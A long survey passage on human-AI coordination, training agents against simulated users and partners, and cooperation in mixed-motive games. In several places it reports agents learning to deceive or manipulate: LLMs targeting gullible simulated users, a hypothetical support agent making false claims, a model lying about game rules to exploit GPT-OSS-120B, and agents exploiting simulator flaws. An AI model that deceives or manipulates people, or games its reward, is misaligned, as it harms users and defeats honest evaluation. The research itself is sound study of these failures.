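A partner who adapts to an agent has to guess what the agent intends to do. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person and an AI who need both a hydrant and an extinguisher to put out a fire. The hydrant is nearer to the person. If the AI expects the person to take the nearest tool whatever the AI does, it will make the long trip to the extinguisher. But if the person is watching, the AI can head for the hydrant, and the person can infer its plan and get the extinguisher instead, which is quicker overall.

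The researchers modelled the person as someone who updates beliefs about the AI's goal g after each move:

P(g | moves so far) ∝ P(g) · Π π(a | s, g)

Here π(a | s, g) is the probability that someone with goal g would make move a in situation s. The researchers learned π from how people move, since people often don't take the shortest path. They then trained an agent with a simulated person who follows π. The simulated person is a frozen partner, but its behaviour changes as it infers the agent's goal.

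People were poor at inferring an AI player's goal from its moves. When the player hadn't been trained to make its goal clear, they picked the right goal out of two only 55 to 60% of the time. They did much better when the researchers trained players to move in ways that made their goals easy for the belief model to infer.

In the main test, 400 people played a game in which each player had to reach one of two goals, and the pair scored if the goals matched. The agent trained with the belief model did significantly better than agents trained with a plain clone, fictitious co-play or maximum entropy training. In simulation, it scored higher than the clone-trained agent when paired with a simulated person who read its intentions (0.77 against 0.66), but lower when the person ignored it (0.58 against 0.63). The model also assumes that the way people form beliefs stays the same over time, which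 may not hold once they get used to an agent.

### Playing with the same agent again

Few studies have looked at how people and agents change together. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, a review from September 2026, found that both sides adapted to each other in only 7 of 50 works. In 23, neither side adapted, because people used the system only once.

Recent experiments suggest that people adapt, but that scores may not show it. In two Overcooked studies described in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people improved over repeated games as they worked out how to share the kitchen, while pairs of a person and an agent stayed at about the same level, probably because the agent could do most of the work alone, which masked any learning by the person. In *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026), people were the only players whose success rate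 rose consistently with all five types of partner. Language models mostly became more accurate but slower, or faster but less accurate.

Two partners who can both adapt may still fail to form a shared convention. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), 109 people played 50 rounds with another person or with OpenAI's GPT-5, taking turns describing pictures and identifying them from their partner's descriptions. People formed conventions with people, and GPT-5 formed them with copies of itself, but the mixed pairs did not.

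People may also treat a partner differently when they know it is an AI. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) found that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages every round, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat with a human partner and unconditional cooperation with an AI. This result may not carry over to a shared kitchen, because the prisoner's dilemma is a mixed-motive game. But it is a reason for caution about agents like Hong and colleagues', which learn how people react to an agent from records of people reacting to each other.

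### When should the agent lead?

An agent has the most reason to lead when it knows something its partner doesn't, or when nobody else will take the initiative. Hong and colleagues observed that people in Overcooked mostly respond to what their partner is doing and rarely try to change it. If the agent only defers to a partner like this, the two can get stuck with a bad division of work.

Who should act can also change with the task. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models share a maze with a person. On each turn, the model either moved its own figure or gave the move to the person, and the team won when either figure reached the target. The three models that could solve nearly every maze alone gave the person the first move about 80% of the time when the person was closer to the target, and almost never otherwise. The fourth, which usually failed alone,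 showed no such pattern. Whenever a model gave away the first move, it recommended a direction, which was reasonable here because only the model could see the whole maze. The people in the study were four of its authors, so it is weak evidence of how others would respond to the advice.

One reason to defer to the partner is that the official score may not reflect their preferences. Suppose a person in the matching game finds A tiring, so that a match on A is worth 7 to them and a match on B is worth 8. Moving them to A raises the official score from 8 to 10 per round but leaves them worse off. They may still follow, because if the agent insists on A, their only choice is between 7 and nothing. A partner's willingness to follow is therefore not evidence that the new convention suits them. In a mixed-motive game, insisting like this can become extortion, and an agent that practises on a simulated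 user may learn to manipulate that user.

Following an AI can also harm people in ways that a single game doesn't measure. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* warns that repeated advice from an AI can gradually reduce the distinct knowledge that made a person useful to the team.

Hong and colleagues warn that an agent with the wrong objective will steer people towards the wrong thing, and they want agents to be properly uncertain about what they know. In the matching game, such uncertainty makes an agent more reluctant to lead. If the agent thinks there is one chance in three that A is worth only 7 to its partner, the expected value of a match on A drops from 10 to 9. With 20 rounds left and an immediate answer, the agent should then try A only if the chance of being followed is at least 0.42, up from 0.21. If it thinks the chance that A is worth only 7 is more than two in three, A is worth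 less than B on average, and the agent should stay on B however willing its partner is to follow.

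## When does an agent learn to exploit the flaws of a simulated partner?

Training an agent with a model of a person rewards whatever works with the model, even if it would fail with the person. In most Overcooked kitchens, for example, agents learned to leave the cooking to a competent clone. The harm depends on how far the model differs from the person and whether the agent can exploit the difference.

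### How small errors add up

A common measure of the difference is total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that the model and the person give to any set of moves. If a person turns left 50% of the time and the model 60%, the total variation is 0.1. Suppose it is at most ε in every situation the agent reaches, the game lasts T steps, and each step earns between 0 and R_max. Then the agent's returns with the two partners satisfy

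|J(π, person) − J(π, model)| ≤ R_max · ε · T(T + 1)/2

To see why, imagine the two games running side by side, with the model making the same move as the person as often as the probabilities allow. Their moves differ with probability at most ε at each step, so the probability that the games have diverged by step t is at most tε. The rewards are identical until the games diverge, and afterwards they differ by at most R_max per step. Adding up R_max · tε over steps 1 to T gives the formula. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this bound for conversations, with the error averaged over the agent's conversations with real users.

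Doubling the length of the game roughly quadruples the bound. With R_max = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 1.4 points over 7 steps and 5.25 over 14. If the only reward comes at the end, as is common when training language models to hold conversations, the bound is R_max · ε · T, which grows in proportion to the length.

For long games, the bound is too loose to be reassuring. In a 400-step game of Overcooked, with 20 points for a soup, an ε of 0.001 allows a difference of about 1,600 points, several times what a good pair scores. The calculation assumes that the first mismatch can ruin the rest of the game, but in practice a cook who steps left instead of right usually still reaches the same pot.

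### Errors that pay

A more serious problem is that designers usually measure ε on records of people interacting with other people or with an older assistant. The bound depends on the error in the situations that the new agent brings about, and training changes those situations.

Suppose a company trains a customer-service agent with a simulated customer, and the agent earns 1 point if the customer leaves satisfied. In the company's records, staff always made a change before saying they had made it, and 70% of customers left satisfied. The simulator reproduces this exactly, so its measured error is zero, but the records contain no false claims that a change was made. Suppose the simulator accepts such a claim 90% of the time, while real customers, who check their bookings, accept it 20% of the time. The agent will learn to make false claims. Its average score rises from 0.7 to 0.9 in training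 but falls from 0.7 to 0.2 with real customers.

The bound still holds in this example. In the situation the agent has learned to create, ε is 0.7, but nobody measured it there, and more training with the same simulator can't reveal it.

Training also tends to select policies whose scores the model overestimates, even when the model is accurate on average. Suppose training compares ten policies, far fewer than it would in practice, and each would score 100 points with people. The model's estimate for each policy is independently 10 points too high or 10 points too low, with equal chance. In 1,023 cases out of 1,024, at least one policy appears to score 110, and training picks one of those.

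Some flaws do little harm because the agent gains nothing from them. The weak Hanabi clone's mistakes, for example, lowered the agent's score, so training did not reward the agent for encouraging them.

### When a language model plays the user

Much of the recent work on this problem concerns language model assistants that talk to people. Training one by reinforcement learning takes many conversations, so designers often have a second language model play the user. They give this user simulator a goal, such as exchanging a pair of shoes, and keep its parameters fixed while the assistant learns.

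*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) treats the user as the transition rule of the assistant's environment, much as a cook whose policy is fixed becomes part of the kitchen. The usual simulator is a chatbot told to act as a person. Because developers train chatbots to be clear and helpful, the users they simulate are cooperative, well-organised and predictable, whereas real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed.

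*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) measured how the same agent's success rate changed when only the user was different. The agent was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, working on τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customers' requests using a company's database and rules. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real users, but in 82.4% to 84.4% when three leading chatbots played the user. With two small models that had no special training as users, its success rates were about 15 and 16 points lower than with real users. With simulators trained to imitate users, its success rates were within 10.3 points of the rate with real users.

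The agent hadn't trained with any of the simulators, so this gap is not itself exploitation. But an agent that trains with such easy users gets little practice with vague or impatient ones.

### Changing only the simulated user

To see how the simulator affects training, Suh and colleagues trained several copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user. Each conversation had up to five turns. The simulator was given the user's goal, which the assistant had to infer. Two other language models scored the whole conversation from 0 to 10, and the assistant's reward was the average of their scores.

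The first simulator was a chatbot playing a user. A second version opened with a real person's message, and a third received a random persona, such as an impatient user. The researchers made the fourth by fine-tuning the same 14-billion-parameter model on people's messages from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots.

They then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each person saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side for at least five turns, chose the better reply each time, and continued from it. People chose the assistant trained with the plain role-player over the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They chose the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator over the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and over the one trained with the role-player 57.3% of the time. Both differences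 were significant.

The next table shows how all the assistants scored on automatic tests. WildBench consists of 1,024 real conversations, each with a checklist for judging the assistant's reply. The other columns show scores out of 100 in new conversations with three of the simulators. The researchers built the last simulator from later WildChat conversations with different assistants, and no assistant in the study trained with it.

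| Simulator used in training | WildBench checklist | With plain role-player | With fine-tuned simulator | With unfamiliar fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Plain role-player | 53.6% | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Role-player, real first message | 56.6% | 87.6 | 78.2 | 74.7 |
| Role-player with personas | 57.7% | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned on people's messages | 61.5% | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

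The trained assistants perform almost equally with the plain role-player. Their performance differs more with the fine-tuned simulators, and the assistant trained on people's messages does best with both. Its lead over the assistant trained with the second kind of role-player grew as conversations with the fine-tuned simulator got longer, but stayed about the same when that role-player was the user. One would expect the lead to grow if small differences between simulated and real users accumulate.

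Suh and colleagues propose testing assistants with unfamiliar simulators as a practical substitute for some tests with people. In their study, these tests correctly ranked the three assistants that people also compared, but exaggerated the gains. The assistant trained with the plain role-player improved by 12 points with the unfamiliar simulator, but people saw no improvement. One likely reason is that the scores came from the same two judges that had supplied the reward in training, and changing the simulated user doesn't remove the judges' flaws.

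More capable models did not make better role-players. When the researchers gave the persona instructions to two newer, more capable models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the resulting assistants beat the untrained one on WildBench 60.0% and 63.3% of the time. The figure with the original 14-billion-parameter model was 61.3%, and the differences are within the margin of error. Fine-tuned simulators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters gave win rates of 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0%, so nearly all of the gain came from the largest model. A more capable chatbot presumably writes more fluently, which doesn't make it more like a person, whereas a larger fine-tuned model can copy people's messages more closely.

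WildBench somewhat favours the fine-tuned simulator because both are drawn from WildChat, though from separate conversations. The human study doesn't have that problem, but it covered only writing tasks and included none of the improved role-players. On WildBench, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the plain role-player was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points, and the two did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. Practice with a realistic simulated user seems to help most when a good answer depends on what the user wants.

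### Gullible users

In these experiments the reward came from judges. If it comes from the simulated user's approval, an assistant can earn more reward by manipulating the user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them.

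Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to pick them out and behaved properly with everyone else, so a test on typical users would have missed the problem. Additional safety training and filtering out bad replies with a language model both helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes leading to subtler manipulation.

A more realistic simulator wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because some real people are gullible too. If a simulator copied them perfectly, ε would be zero, but manipulating them would still earn the most approval because the reward is flawed.

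### A user who is too predictable

Many later experiments reward the result of the conversation instead of the user's approval. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains customer-service agents by comparing the company's database after the conversation with what it should contain. The agent gets no reward for convincing a simulated customer that a booking exists if the booking isn't in the database. It can still learn tricks for getting information out of one particular simulator, such as phrasing a question to draw out extra hints.

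Zeng and colleagues tested for this by training two agents with the same simulator, DeepSeek-V3.2, at different temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its words:

P(word) ∝ exp(score of word / temperature)

If the model chooses between two words with probabilities of 70% and 30% at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the 70% to 99.98%. The simulated customer then phrases things nearly the same way every time.

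The agent trained at temperature 0.1 earned more reward in training, and sooner, than the one trained at 1.0. Both were then tested on τ²-bench, a newer version of the customer-service test. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, the low-temperature agent's scores stayed high throughout training. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the customer, its score on shopping tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The high-temperature agent's scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and eventually passed those of the low-temperature agent.

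The higher training reward alone is weak evidence that the agent exploited the simulated customer's flaws, because a predictable customer is easier to serve. The later decline in its scores with GPT-4.1 is better evidence, because its scores with the training customer held up. But the curves don't identify which habits caused the decline, and GPT-4.1 is itself a simulator. Stopping after 600 steps would have avoided most of the decline, though nothing in the training reward indicated when to stop.

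### A user who gives too much away

Wang and colleagues studied simulators that accept bad work or reveal the answer too early. In one task, an assistant helps a user revise a document, and the reward measures how closely the final text matches a target that the simulator can see. In the other, the assistant helps a simulated student solve a math problem. The table compares an untrained assistant with three trained versions.

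| Training | Editing score | Correct mathematics answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Fixed records of conversations | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Conversations with a prompted simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Conversations with a recalibrated simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

Training with the prompted simulator made the assistant worse at editing than no training at all. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the simulator agreeing with whatever the assistant does. The simulator's tendency to reveal the answer may explain the result better, since the assistant got no reward for approval alone. An assistant that learns to get the target text from a user who reveals it will struggle with one who doesn't. In mathematics, however, training with the same kind of simulator seems to have helped.

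Training on fixed records of expert conversations avoids the need for a simulator, but Wang and colleagues prove that its error can also grow with the square of the conversation's length. If a tutor trained this way confuses the student with a mistake in the first turn, the conversation no longer resembles those in the records, and the tutor has never practised recovering from its own mistakes.

Recalibration here meant fine-tuning the simulator on 16,028 editing conversations and 1,860 mathematics conversations. A much larger language model, not a person, played the user in these conversations and in the final test. The experiment therefore shows that an assistant does better when its practice partner resembles its eventual partner, but it provides little evidence about real users. The recalibrated simulator clearly beat the prompted one in editing, but its lead over fixed records there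 was smaller than the variation between runs.

### Users who leave things out

Simulated users also tend to say everything the agent needs to know. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, made them less informative by replacing sentences in their replies with "[inaudible]" at a set rate. The simulator received no record of what the agent had missed, so its goals and information stayed the same. The table gives success rates for a 4-billion-parameter agent on τ²-bench's shopping tasks and on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks.

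| Agent's training | τ²-bench, full replies | τ²-bench, 40% masked | ToolWOZ, full replies | ToolWOZ, 40% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Standard, full replies | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| Standard, 40% masked | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |
| STAGPO, 40% masked | 51.0% | 42.7% | 87.1% | 81.5% |

With standard training, practising on masked replies didn't help the agent handle them. Neither mixing several masking rates nor raising the rate gradually improved its performance by more than the variation between runs.

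The agent struggled to tell which missing details mattered. When told in its prompt that replies might be incomplete, it asked questions about five times as often after a masked reply, but its success barely changed. The researchers also replayed 150 conversations from a point where masking seemed to have removed something important. Asking the user to repeat that one reply achieved 41% of the gain from restoring it, compared with 12% for asking after every masked reply. The 41% fell to 25% when the researchers counted only the 105 cases that passed a closer check.

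Standard training offers little help in learning such distinctions, because it gives every turn in a conversation the same credit. For each task, the program runs a group of conversations and calculates

credit = (this conversation's reward − group average) / spread of rewards in the group

When every turn in a conversation gets the same credit, asking for a missing date is rewarded as much as repeating a failed search. STAGPO, the researchers' own method, scores each turn separately. Before each action, the agent writes down what the task needs, what is missing and how it is trying to fill the gap. The program uses these notes to group turns from different conversations in which the agent faced the same situation. A turn gets extra credit if its conversation went on to do better than the others in the group, and loses credit if it did worse.

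On ToolWOZ with masked replies, STAGPO beat standard training by 6.7 points. Most of this gain seems to come from better credit assignment, because the same agent scored 80.8% with masked replies after STAGPO training on full replies alone. A 2-billion-parameter agent gained more from the masking, scoring 76.8% with it and 72.9% without it. On τ²-bench, the larger agent scored only one point higher with STAGPO than with the best rival method, a difference well within the noise.

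All the users were simulated, and the agent can see from the "[inaudible]" marker that something is missing, whereas a person who forgets to mention a date leaves no such sign. The results still give reason not to assume that a harder simulator will produce a more robust agent.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Fitting the simulator to human data has the strongest support, because Suh and colleagues changed only that and people preferred the result. But the data have to suit the agent being trained. Their fine-tuned simulator learned from people's conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and as an assistant improves, its conversations with users will differ from those.

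Phan and colleagues trained a user simulator, MIMESIS, on people's messages and on their own accounts of why they sent each message and how they felt about the reply. They then rewarded it for showing 13 habits of real users, such as keeping their criteria to themselves, changing their requirements or not answering questions properly. They froze a 9-billion-parameter version and trained an agent with it on a mixture of tasks. For comparison, they trained another agent the same way with GPT-5.5 as the user.

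The test covered eight kinds of task, three of them new to the agents, and used nine simulators that neither agent had encountered. The agent trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine, averaging 29.54 points to the other agent's 26.10. Its lead ranged from 1.46 points with Claude Opus 5 to 4.55 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Because MIMESIS is a small model, this result agrees with Suh and colleagues' finding that a more capable chatbot isn't necessarily a better practice user.

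Adding a coach raised the average to 31.09. After each conversation, the coach reads the simulator's private reasoning and its next message, and writes a short note on how the agent could have replied better. Training then reinforces the words in the agent's reply that would have been more likely if the agent had seen the note. Like STAGPO, this gives feedback on individual turns. It also relies more on the simulator, so errors in the simulated reasoning could pass to the agent. The agent still improved with all nine unfamiliar simulated users, though this is weaker evidence about people than a human study would be.

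Tests with people give some support for making simulated users more varied. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026) developed a program that writes different instructions for each simulated customer. One customer might give an order number only when asked, and another might answer one question at a time. An automatic search revised the program to make its customers resemble real ones on 19 measures of behaviour. The search rewarded the program for fooling a classifier trained to spot simulated users and for covering the range of real behaviour. Without the second reward, the search might have exploited flaws in the classifier, much as an agent exploits flaws in a simulator.

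The researchers fine-tuned one agent on successful conversations with ordinary simulated customers and another on successful conversations with a mix of ordinary and varied simulated customers. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the second agent completed 36.4% of tasks and the first 29.5%. People reported unwanted actions in 10.2% of the second agent's chats and 18.6% of the first's. If the chats were split about evenly between the agents, chance could easily produce a 7-point difference in success. Both agents learned by imitating successful conversations, which gives an agent less opportunity to search for a simulator's weaknesses than reinforcement learning does.

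The temperature experiment is evidence that variety helps under reinforcement learning, but only with simulated customers. Personas also helped in Suh and colleagues' automatic tests, though less than human data did. Random variation can't add kinds of behaviour that the underlying model never produces.

Recalibrating the simulator during training could in principle account for the agent's changing behaviour. The designer would let people talk to the partly trained agent, update the simulator with those conversations, and continue training. This would measure ε on the partly trained agent's conversations, as the bound requires. Suh and colleagues suggest this for future work, while Wang and colleagues recalibrated their simulator only once, before training began. Suh and colleagues also suggest starting simulated conversations partway through real ones. If the simulator supplies only the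 last two turns instead of all seven, the factor T(T + 1)/2 in the bound falls from 28 to 3.

The remaining remedy is to penalise the agent for departing from human play, as in the Hanabi and driving studies, so that it stays in situations where designers have checked the simulator.

In their analysis of fixed records, Wang and colleagues show that an agent whose choices stay close to the recorded ones also reaches similar situations, which is a reason to expect this to work. The experimental evidence is weaker, since the gain in Hanabi was not significant and the driving results were mixed.

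In the customer-service example, the agent gains 0.2 points in training by making a false claim, so any penalty above 0.2 would prevent it. The same penalty would prevent a new, honest way of helping that was worth 0.1 points more to real customers. A strong enough penalty would have stopped the Overcooked agent from learning to leave a plate beside its partner.

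## What does a fixed partner teach when interests differ?

Even a perfectly accurate simulator can teach an agent to treat people badly, as it can when the simulated users are gullible. The agent's best response to a partner is also best for that partner in a common-payoff game, but in a mixed-motive game the agent may earn the most by taking from its partner.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

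The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. As before, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

If the frozen partner always cooperates, the agent earns 3 points a round by cooperating and 5 by defecting. Nothing the agent does changes the partner's next move, so the agent's best response is to defect every time, which leaves the partner with nothing.

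Tit-for-tat, which opens by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the 1980s, as *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (2024) recounts. The best response to it depends on δ, the chance that there will be another round. Tit-for-tat is always either about to cooperate or about to defect, so the agent needs only one fixed choice for each case. That leaves three ways to play from the start, with these expected totals:

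always cooperate: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

always defect: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

alternate, defecting first: 5 + 0 + 5δ² + 0 + … = 5/(1 − δ²)

Cooperating does at least as well as constant defection if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 1/2. It does at least as well as alternating if 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, which means δ ≥ 2/3. Steady cooperation is therefore best once δ reaches 2/3, which corresponds to an average game length of three rounds. In Garrido-Merchán's example, the equivalent of δ was only 0.6, so alternation did best.

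### A partner who takes the larger share

A fixed partner can also make the agent accept an unfair deal. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, describe players who do this while remembering only the last round. One of their extortioners cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after it alone cooperated, 7/26 after it alone defected, and never after both defected. Whatever the other player does, the long-run average scores per round satisfy

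extortioner's score − 1 = 3 · (other player's score − 1)

Mutual defection gives each player 1 point a round. For every point the agent gains above that, the extortioner gains three. The agent does best by cooperating every round. The extortioner then defects with probability 2/13 after cooperating and cooperates with probability 7/26 after defecting, so on average it cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds. The agent averages 3 · 7/11 = 21/11 points a round, and the extortioner averages (3 · 7 + 5 · 4)/11 = 41/11.

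| Frozen partner | Best response in a long game | Agent's score per round | Partner's score per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Always defect | 5 | 0 |
| Always defects | Always defect | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Extortioner | Always cooperate | 1.91 | 3.73 |

So the same learning algorithm can learn to exploit its partner, cooperate fairly with it or submit to it, depending on the partner's rule. An agent that has learned to cooperate fairly with tit-for-tat plays exactly like one that has learned to submit to the extortioner.

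People can also end up submitting to an extortionate partner. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) paired people with computer programs that used fixed strategies. In long games where people knew they were playing a computer, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones. Over half of the extortionate programs finished with a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them.

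### Learning to reciprocate

An agent trained only with a tit-for-tat partner learns to cooperate whatever its partner has just done, rather than to play tit-for-tat. If the agent defects, the quickest way to restore cooperation is to cooperate while the partner retaliates. An agent that has learned this will earn nothing from a partner who always defects.

A mixed population can correct this. Suppose three quarters of the partners play tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, and δ is 0.95, so a game lasts 20 rounds on average. An agent that always cooperates averages 45 points, and one that always defects averages 23. An agent that cooperates until its partner defects, then always defects, averages 49.75, the highest possible average with this population.

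Unconditional cooperators have the opposite effect. Suppose the population contains only them and tit-for-tat players. The agent can tell them apart by defecting once, cooperating in the next round, and seeing whether the partner retaliates. With a tit-for-tat player, the agent scores 0.85 points less than it would by always cooperating. With an unconditional cooperator, it can defect from the third round on and gain about 38 points. If even one partner in forty is an unconditional cooperator, the agent's best response is to test every partner by defecting once.

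### Visiting strangers in Melting Pot

Melting Pot, a set of tests from DeepMind, has 21 multiplayer game worlds and about 85 test scenarios (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*). The agents under test train with each other in a world and then play with a "background population" of agents they have never met, whose policies are fixed. The tested agents are the minority in some scenarios and the majority in others. Their score is their own average reward and doesn't include the background players' rewards.

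In Clean Up, seven players eat apples. The apples stop growing if nobody cleans the river, but cleaning earns nothing. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, eight players gather "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, which determine their payoffs when they meet.

Leibo and colleagues used each of three learning algorithms to train self-interested agents, which maximised their own reward, and prosocial agents, which maximised the group's average reward. They also trained "exploiters" directly with each background population, so the exploiters were learning a best response to frozen partners. The table gives raw scores, with ranges across the three algorithms.

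| Test | Self-interested | Prosocial | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up, among themselves | 0 | 37–189 | – |
| Clean Up, visiting altruists who clean | 92–331 | 291–380 | 723 |
| Clean Up, joined by free riders | 0 | 4–28 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, among themselves | 7 | 19–23 | – |
| Prisoner's dilemma, visiting cooperators | 21–31 | 6 | 56 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, visiting players who retaliate | 33–52 | 8–10 | 61 |

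Self-interested agents earned no reward in Clean Up when left to themselves but did well by free-riding on altruists. The scenario's designers considered free-riding the right response because the background players cleaned the river whatever the visitors did. An exploiter trained with free riders scored zero because the free riders would never clean, and cleaning was not worthwhile for an agent that cared only about its own reward.

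The prosocial agents did far better among themselves in the prisoner's dilemma, but scored much lower than the self-interested ones when visiting unconditional cooperators. They also did worse with players who cooperate until others have defected on them twice. The designers had expected visitors to do best with these players by cooperating until near the end. Defecting may have worked better because these players retaliated against everyone, not just the visitor who had defected.

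On average across the games, background players earned more when the visitors were prosocial, but the main score doesn't include their earnings. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to over 50 worlds and 250 scenarios. Self-interested agents again did better overall, but prosocial agents did best in Clean Up, the prisoner's dilemma and several other games. In one test based on Overcooked, an agent that moved at random beat all the trained agents by staying out of the way of competent background cooks. Carroll and colleagues' agent had similarly left the work to a human model.

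*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest that used four of the worlds. On the main score, 8 of 23 teams beat the best earlier method across 51 unseen scenarios. The winner wrote a separate program by hand for each world. Teams with high scores often left the background players badly off. In one game, two of the tested agents killed the only background player and shared the territory.

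In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later used the contest results to estimate each entry's social abilities. The top entries did especially well in scenarios that didn't call for these abilities, and some lower-scoring entries seemed better at reciprocating. The successor contest, described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, tests how well language models find opportunities for mutual gain with unfamiliar partners.

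### Shaping a partner who is still learning

When both players learn, an agent's behaviour also affects what its partner becomes. An ordinary learner ignores this. It adjusts its parameters θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its expected return given the partner's current parameters θ₂. The method in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), known as LOLA, instead increases

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η · ∇_θ₂ V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

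Δθ₂ is the change the partner is about to make to improve its own return, and η sets its size. Since Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the agent can look for behaviour that leads its partner to learn something useful to the agent. With a frozen partner, Δθ₂ is zero and LOLA reduces to ordinary training.

*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) recounts that ordinary learners tend to end up always defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, whereas two LOLA agents learn tit-for-tat. Each LOLA agent is still self-interested, but it takes into account that its partner will learn to defect if defecting brings more reward.

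The computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for large language models. M-FOS (Lu et al., 2022) instead treats the partner's whole course of learning as one long game, in which each move is a change of policy and each reward is the return from an episode.

Shaping doesn't have to benefit the partner. An extortioner with a fixed strategy can shape a learning partner. Press and Dyson simulated an extortioner with an extortion factor of 5 and a partner that kept making small changes to raise its own score. In every run, the partner ended up cooperating fully and scored 1.59 a round, while the extortioner scored 3.94.

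### Language models against fixed opponents

Language models can play these games well without special training. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025), they matched or beat the best of 240 classical strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament. But those strategies had not been trained to exploit language models.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tried that in a game called Trust-and-Split. Two players divide ten coins each round. Each privately draws rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values a coin at 10 while the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message, then states how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. Honest players who always give the coins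 to whoever values them more average 50 points each per round. If both always ask for all ten coins, they average 27.5 each.

The researchers froze OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, and trained a much smaller model against it for the smaller model's own reward. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one. For example, it claimed that scissors beat rock so that it would appear to value the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim. A single training run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result.

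They then trained a new learner against frozen agents that had been trained with Advantage Alignment. The learner couldn't exploit these agents, and it learned to cooperate. The partner was frozen in both experiments, but only the Advantage Alignment agents kept the learner from gaining by being greedy.

Advantage Alignment builds reciprocity into training. An action's advantage, A, measures how much better the action turned out than expected. Ordinary training reinforces the agent's action at step t in proportion to its own advantage, A₁(t). Advantage Alignment uses

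A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · Σ_{k<t} γ^{t−k} · A₁(k)

where A₂ is the partner's advantage, β sets how much the extra term counts, and γ makes older rounds matter less. If the agent has done well lately, the sum is positive and training reinforces actions that help the partner. If it has done badly, the sum is negative and training reinforces actions that hurt the partner.

### Are accommodating agents easy to exploit?

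An agent trained only to increase the pair's total reward is easy to exploit. In Trust-and-Split, Piche and colleagues compared such agents with Advantage Alignment agents and with greedy agents, which had trained in self-play to increase their own reward.

| First agent and second agent | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Total-reward and total-reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
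| Total-reward and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and total-reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

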